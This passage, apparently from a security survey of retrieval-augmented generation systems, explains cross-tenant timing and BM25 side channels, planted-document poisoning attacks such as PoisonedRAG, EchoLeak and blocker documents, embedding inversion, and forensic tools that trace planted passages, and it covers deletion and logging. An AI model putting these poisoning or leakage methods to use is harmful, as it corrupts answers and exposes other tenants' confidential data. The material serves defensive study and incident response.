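An employee who can add documents to her own tenant can use this hint to measure the highest similarity score among the hidden chunks. Suppose the system fetches only the single closest chunk, and she adds a document whose similarity to the question she has calculated as 0.80. The search returns her document if no hidden chunk scores higher, and returns nothing otherwise. Each new document with a score at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, so seven are enough to find the highest hidden score to within 0.01 (1/2⁷ ≈ 0.008). She needs to know the embedding model, and an approximate index would cause some errors.

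Some systems hide the gaps by fetching more chunks until they have enough permitted ones, but the extra work takes time. Imagine that each batch of 10 takes 5 milliseconds. If the 40 closest chunks belong to other tenants, the system needs at least five batches and 25 milliseconds instead of 5. The language model's response time varies much more than that, but an attacker can repeat the question and take the average. If response times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the average of n responses has a standard error of:

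200 / √n

With 1,600 repetitions this falls to 5 milliseconds, which would make a 20-millisecond difference detectable. An attacker who can query the database directly, without waiting for the language model, would need far fewer repetitions. Limiting requests per account slows the attack, and rounding response times up to a fixed value largely prevents it.

Filtering before the search avoids the missing results, because the system always picks from the user's own documents. It may not remove every trace of the other tenants, however. In a hybrid system, the BM25 weight of a word depends on how rare it is, and a shared index may count this across all tenants. A common formula for the weight is:

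weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of documents in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the index holds 10,000 documents and the employee adds one that mentions the code name of a secret project. If no other document contains the name, n is 1 and the weight is 8.8. If another company has nine documents about the project, n is 10 and the weight is 6.9. The search returns only her document in both cases, but its score reveals whether other documents contain the name. Hiding scores from users makes the leak much harder to exploit, and calculating the weights separately for each tenant prevents it.

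### Separate indexes, namespaces and servers

Operators can also keep tenants apart by storing their vectors separately, though the cheapest design puts all the vectors in one index and relies on the filter. A filtered index covers only the records with a certain label, so each tenant can have its own index over a shared table. A namespace is a named section of a database, and each search runs inside one. The most expensive design gives every tenant a separate server with its own credentials.

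| Design | Rewritten filter, as in Spring AI | Missing ownership check, as in ChromaDB | Code running on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index with a tenant filter | exposes all tenants | can expose all tenants | exposes all tenants |
| Filtered index per tenant | exposes all tenants | can expose all tenants | exposes all tenants |
| Namespace or collection per tenant | exposes one tenant | can expose all tenants | exposes all tenants |
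| Server per tenant | exposes one tenant | exposes one tenant | exposes one tenant |

A filtered index speeds up the search but adds little protection, because the records are still in one table and a rewritten filter can reach them all. Namespaces do protect against a rewritten filter if the application takes the namespace from the user's login, not from the request, and the attacker can't run other database commands. Separating the data was not enough in ChromaDB, where the server would open any collection for a user who had its ID.

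Separating tenants does not increase the storage needed for their own vectors. A vector of 768 numbers at 4 bytes each takes about 3 kilobytes, so 1,000 tenants with 10,000 chunks each need about 31 gigabytes in every design. Running a separate server for each tenant does take more memory, even though most of the servers are idle. If each server needs at least 1 gigabyte, 1,000 servers need at least 1,000 gigabytes. Copying shared documents for every tenant also takes more storage, since 10,000 shared chunks take 31 megabytes in a common index but 31 gigabytes if each tenant has a copy.

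Giving each tenant its own index can also reduce the computation needed for a search. An exhaustive search through one tenant's 10,000 vectors takes about 7.7 million multiplications, compared with 7.7 billion for all 10 million vectors. A small tenant may therefore not need an approximate search, which avoids the errors that such a search introduces. Timing and result counts also stop depending on other tenants' documents, though tenants on the same machine can still slow each other down.

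As a reasonable compromise, an operator can give the tenants with the most sensitive data their own servers and separate the rest by namespace. Tenants who share a server depend on its login and ownership checks, so the operator should test these by logging in as one tenant and requesting another tenant's collection by its ID. This test would have exposed the missing ownership check in ChromaDB's Python and Rust servers.

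## How the cases differ in detection and repair

The table below places each case on the three axes and adds what an operator would need to know for a clean-up.

| Case | Property harmed | Access needed | Stage | Trace left | Where to detect it | Repair | Earlier state restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | integrity | add documents | write path | planted passages | uploads, retrieval logs | remove the passages and their copies | yes, except answers already used |
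| ConfusedPilot | mainly integrity | add documents | write path | a file with a named author | file history, retrieval logs | delete the file and update the index | yes, unless colleagues copied the claim |
| EchoLeak | confidentiality | add documents, by email | write path | the email, an outgoing request | incoming mail, outgoing traffic | delete the email, close the route out | no |
| Blocker documents | availability | add documents | write path | planted documents | refusals despite relevant results | remove the documents | yes |
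| Black-Hole | availability | write vectors | storage | vectors that don't match their text | checks on stored vectors | delete the vectors | yes |
| VectorSmuggle | confidentiality | write vectors | storage | altered vectors | signatures, re-embedding | embed the text again | no |
| Cache poisoning | integrity | ask questions | semantic cache | a cache entry, until it expires | the moment of a cache match | delete the entry | yes, except answers already used |
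| Embedding inversion | confidentiality | read stored vectors | storage | none after the copying | exports and file access | close the access | no |
| Membership inference, extraction | confidentiality | ask questions | read path | the questions | question logs | restrict access to the documents | no |
| Spring AI filter flaws | all three | ask questions | metadata filter | altered filters | database query logs | upgrade, restore deleted text | in part |
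| ChromaToast | all three | reach the server | storage | a failed request, a downloaded model | server and network logs | rebuild the server, change its passwords | in part |
| ChromaDB tenant flaws | all three | an account and a collection ID | permission check | requests for another tenant's data | request logs | enforce ownership, restore data | in part |

The cases differ most in the last column. An operator who finds a planted passage can remove it, and the next search will work as it did before. If an outsider has read a confidential document, nothing the operator does to the store can undo the disclosure.

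Even a successful repair fixes only the store. An employee who relied on document P to arrange 26 weeks of leave still has the wrong dates and needs to be told.

Inversion is the hardest case to investigate because the thief reconstructs the text on another computer. The victim's logs can show at most the copying. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado et al., 2026) points out that the database's audit logs miss even that when an insider copies the raw index file. Even if a commercial embedding service notices the thief's queries, it has no obvious way to tell whose vector they concern.

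### Tracing a wrong answer to a planted passage

Suppose the employee reports that the assistant promised her 26 weeks. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, needs only her question and the wrong answer:

1. It retrieves the top-k passages for the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each passage tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
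3. It sets the flagged passages aside and searches again, so lower-ranked passages take their places.
4. It stops when it has k passages that the model considers harmless.

The repeated search is necessary because an attacker may have planted more than k passages. If the operator removed only those in the first results, the rest would move up into the results and produce the same false answer.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three datasets against both versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack with planted commands, using five planted passages per question. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the passages correctly, missing at most 3.2% of the planted ones and wrongly flagging 0.4% to 2.7% of the genuine ones. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the planted text included the correct answer as camouflage or a false statement meant to mislead the judging model.

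At a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, a system that examines five genuine passages for each of 100 reports will wrongly flag about 14 of the 500 passages. An operator should therefore move flagged passages out of the search index and have someone read them before deleting any.

RAGForensics also helps separate attacks from ordinary mistakes. After removing the flagged passages, the operator asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the researchers attribute the error to the model. That conclusion is safe only if the tool found every planted passage.

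### Why blockers escaped the first tool

RAGForensics does badly on planted text that causes refusals. Several of the same researchers found this when they built a successor, RAGOrigin, described in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). These are the shares of planted texts that each tool missed:

| Attack | RAGForensics, Natural Questions | RAGForensics, HotpotQA | RAGOrigin, both datasets |
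|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocker documents | 61% | 84% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 77% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 87% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 54% | 0% |

After the researchers deleted everything RAGForensics flagged, blockers still worked in 68% of Natural Questions cases and 89% of HotpotQA cases. They believe instructions inside the planted texts misled the judging model.

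RAGOrigin relies on measurements instead of a model's verdict. It ranks the store by similarity to the question and has the model answer from one group of k passages at a time, until only half of the groups give the reported answer. It then scores every passage u in those groups:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the passage's similarity to the question. SC measures how well a language model can predict the question after reading the passage, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, then clusters the passages into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one. It treats the high-scoring group as planted.

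On these two datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine passages. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. But the clustering always produces two groups, so it would flag some passages even after an error that no attack caused. The operator has to establish separately that an attack took place.

### Tracing in 2026

Newer tools try to locate the planted text more precisely or find it sooner. RAGCharacter, from *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), looks for the responsible words inside a passage. This helps when someone has added one false sentence to a long, otherwise accurate wiki page, because deleting the whole chunk would also remove accurate text.

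The tool reruns the original prompt with parts of it hidden, first whole chunks, then sentences and phrases, to find the smallest piece whose absence stops the wrong answer. By default it tests at most five chunks, five sentences and 12 phrases per round, for up to three rounds. Cui and Liu report that, in tests with six language models, it struck the best balance between finding the right words and flagging too many. Repetition could still cause problems, because hiding one of five planted passages that make the same claim leaves four others to support it.

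*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which works before the system answers and so doesn't depend on a complaint. TRACE uses the model's gradients to find the words in each passage that most influence the answer, and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several passages. It requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

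In its balanced setting, TRACE flagged about 88% of poisoned result sets and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the same answer, although this test used only 17 questions. Agreement between passages makes RobustRAG more likely to accept an answer and TRACE more likely to flag the results as poisoned. Neither approach is reliable without information about who wrote the passages. TRACE should also miss attacks that plant a single document, because there is no repetition to detect.

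Chen and colleagues also reran RAGForensics with three small open models as the judge. It caught 85% to 99% of PoisonedRAG cases, so its results depend partly on which model an operator can run.

Tracing from complaints is also vulnerable to false complaints from an attacker. RAGForensics tells its judge to ignore the truth, so a false report that "16 weeks" is wrong would probably lead it to flag the genuine leave policy. RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter assume that users report honestly. An operator should check a reported answer against an authoritative source before removing anything that supports it.

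### The copies a deletion must reach

Finding document P is only the start, because the system may have copied its contents to several other places:

| Copy | Why it can survive | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | overlap puts the same sentence in two chunks | delete every chunk with the document's ID |
| Vectors | they may sit in a separate database | delete them together with their chunks |
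| Search index | it may only mark a vector as deleted | rebuild the index, or destroy an encryption key |
| Semantic cache | it holds a finished answer, without the document | delete every answer that used the document |
| Backups | restoring one brings the document back | keep a list of deletions and apply it again |
| Agent memory | it keeps facts or instructions for later sessions | search the memory by source and date |

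Text copied into caches and agent memory is easy to miss because it may look nothing like the original. For example, a cached reply of "You get 26 weeks" doesn't mention P. If the cache records which chunks the model read for each answer, the operator can use P's ID to find that reply. Otherwise, the safest course is to empty the cache, which requires some extra model calls while it refills.

People also make copies, as Bob might of Eve's false sales figures, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The operator can look for them by searching for the false claim.

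### What a vector index does with a deleted vector

Many vector databases use HNSW, an index that links neighbouring vectors in a graph. A search moves along the links towards the query, so removing a vector can break the route to others. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) addresses the resulting "unreachable points", vectors that are still in the index but that searches can no longer find.

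HNSW therefore usually postpones the removal. *Curator* (2024), a paper on indexes for stores with many tenants, explains that HNSW marks the vector as deleted and leaves it out of search results. The old numbers remain until a new vector reuses its slot. This might happen quickly in a busy store, but in an archive that nobody adds to, the deleted vector could remain indefinitely. Other kinds of index typically remove deleted vectors at once.

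Operators have a practical reason to accept the delay. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes an experiment that deleted 80% of the vectors in stages. Marking vectors as deleted let searches find 5 to 10 percentage points more of the correct neighbours than the paper's own removal method did. The removal method made searches much faster and freed memory. Periodically rebuilding the index also let searches find more correct neighbours than removal did, by 2 to 5 points.

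Chakraborttii and colleagues checked whether deleted data remained on disk. They put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into ChromaDB and deleted 500 through its normal interface. ChromaDB then returned nothing for the deleted records, but the researchers still read all 500 vectors, almost unchanged, from the index file. FAISS's standard HNSW index has no delete function and returns an error if a program tries to delete a vector.

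The paper also counts Weaviate, another vector database, among the systems that keep deleted vectors, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers couldn't read Weaviate's files directly and saw only that the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. A database may record a deletion first and remove the vectors later, so the growth doesn't show how long the vectors stay.

A thief can sometimes recover useful text from these leftovers. From 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. It recovered almost nothing from 100 real intensive-care notes, with a ROUGE-L score below 1 out of 100. A thief who keeps the file could recover more later if attacks improve.

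Marking a vector as deleted is therefore a good repair for poisoning, because P does no harm on the disk as long as no search returns it. It is a poor one for a privacy request, because an employee who asks the company to erase her medical file wants the data removed from the disk as well.

As a remedy, Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and then destroying the key. In their test, this took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced the recovery of personal details to zero. The method works only if every copy of the key is gone, and they warn that SQLite, a common small database, leaves deleted keys readable in its file until something overwrites them. A backup made before the encryption also holds the original vectors.

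### What an investigator needs in the logs

A record of questions and answers is not enough to trace a planted passage, because the investigator also needs to know what the model read. For each answer, RAGCharacter records:

- the ranked search results, with an ID for each chunk
- the chunks that went into the prompt, since the system may have left some out
- the full prompt and the answer
- the position of each chunk within the prompt

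Saving the exact text of the prompt matters because documents change. If an answer came from a deleted file, as in ConfusedPilot, an investigator could still read the false report in the saved prompt but could not find it using only the file's ID.

The log needs more fields for the other cases. The uploader's name and the upload time connect a planted passage to an account. For Spring AI, the log should contain the filter exactly as the database received it, because the attacker's change appears only there. For a cached answer, it should identify the entry and the user whose question created it. The tenant, the similarity scores and the embedding model's version help explain why a search returned a particular chunk. The number of vectors each request returned could reveal someone copying the store through its normal interface.

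This requires little storage. Five chunks of 800 tokens come to about 16 kilobytes at four characters per token, so a million questions would need about 16 gigabytes.

Privacy is the bigger drawback. Palanisamy and colleagues list query logs among the places where a RAG system can expose sensitive information. A log with full prompts also contains pieces of the documents, so it needs the same access rules as the store. Erasure requests have to cover the log too, so an operator should decide in advance how long to keep the full text.

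### Whether embeddings are personal data

The legal status of embeddings affects what a company must do after a theft. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention embeddings, but it defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

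The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The opinion concerns trained models, so it doesn't settle the question for embedding stores. But if regulators reason about vectors in the same way, embeddings of short texts about people would probably count as personal data, since Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names in short clinical notes.

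The case is less clear for long chunks, because the evidence that their text can be recovered is much weaker. A product manual's embedding would not normally relate to any person. But a vector with an employee's name in its metadata is easy to connect to her even if nobody can invert it. The company can often make the connection too, by matching the vector to the source text it still holds.

Even if the vectors are personal data, the company doesn't always have to report the theft. The GDPR requires it to notify the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it generally has to tell the people affected as well. The company has a good argument against notification if the stolen vectors were encrypted and the key is safe, but not if they were readable embeddings of leave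 requests. It would be unwise to argue that such embeddings are only numbers.

Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that merely marking vectors as deleted may also breach the right to erasure. Their concern is reasonable, but they overstate the legal support for it. They cite the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 5/2019 for a rule that erasure must be verifiable and irreversible, but those guidelines are about removing results from search engines.

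### Which axis predicts the remedy

Blocker documents use poisoning to attack availability. Because the method is poisoning, the repair is the same as for PoisonedRAG. The effect on availability changes detection, however, as the results for RAGForensics show.

Inversion usually depends on an earlier access failure, such as a stolen backup. The operator can repair the access failure but not the inversion. In some cases there is no access failure, as when a hosting company inverts vectors its customers sent it. Because the company's access was legitimate, the customers can only encrypt the vectors or move them elsewhere.

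The pipeline stage best predicts the remedy because it identifies the component that needs cleaning or fixing. Bodea and colleagues similarly find that, for privacy, the point where a leak originates is directly tied to the point where a defence would apply. The property harmed is a weaker predictor. PoisonedRAG and cache poisoning both harm integrity, but the operator has to delete a document in the first case and a cache entry in the second.

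The access an attacker needs is the weakest predictor of the remedy. Cache poisoning, membership inference and the Spring AI attack all require only the ability to ask the system questions. Operators fix cache poisoning by deleting a cache entry and the Spring AI attack by upgrading the software, while membership inference leaves nothing to clean up.

However, the stage at which an attack begins does not predict whether a repair will restore the earlier state. The property harmed is the better guide. EchoLeak and PoisonedRAG both begin on the write path, and in both cases the operator deletes the planted text. Deletion largely ends the PoisonedRAG attack, but it can't recover the data that EchoLeak has already sent to an outsider.

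Xu and colleagues add a separate label for how far an investigator has to search, which none of the three axes shows. It distinguishes attacks on known questions or records from those meant to affect many future questions or recover unknown content. The broader kind accounts for 31 of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address it. Tracing starts from one complaint and finds the passages behind one answer. If an attacker has planted text for 100 questions, the text for the other 99 may remain until someone complains about those answers, so the investigator should also check everything else the same account uploaded.
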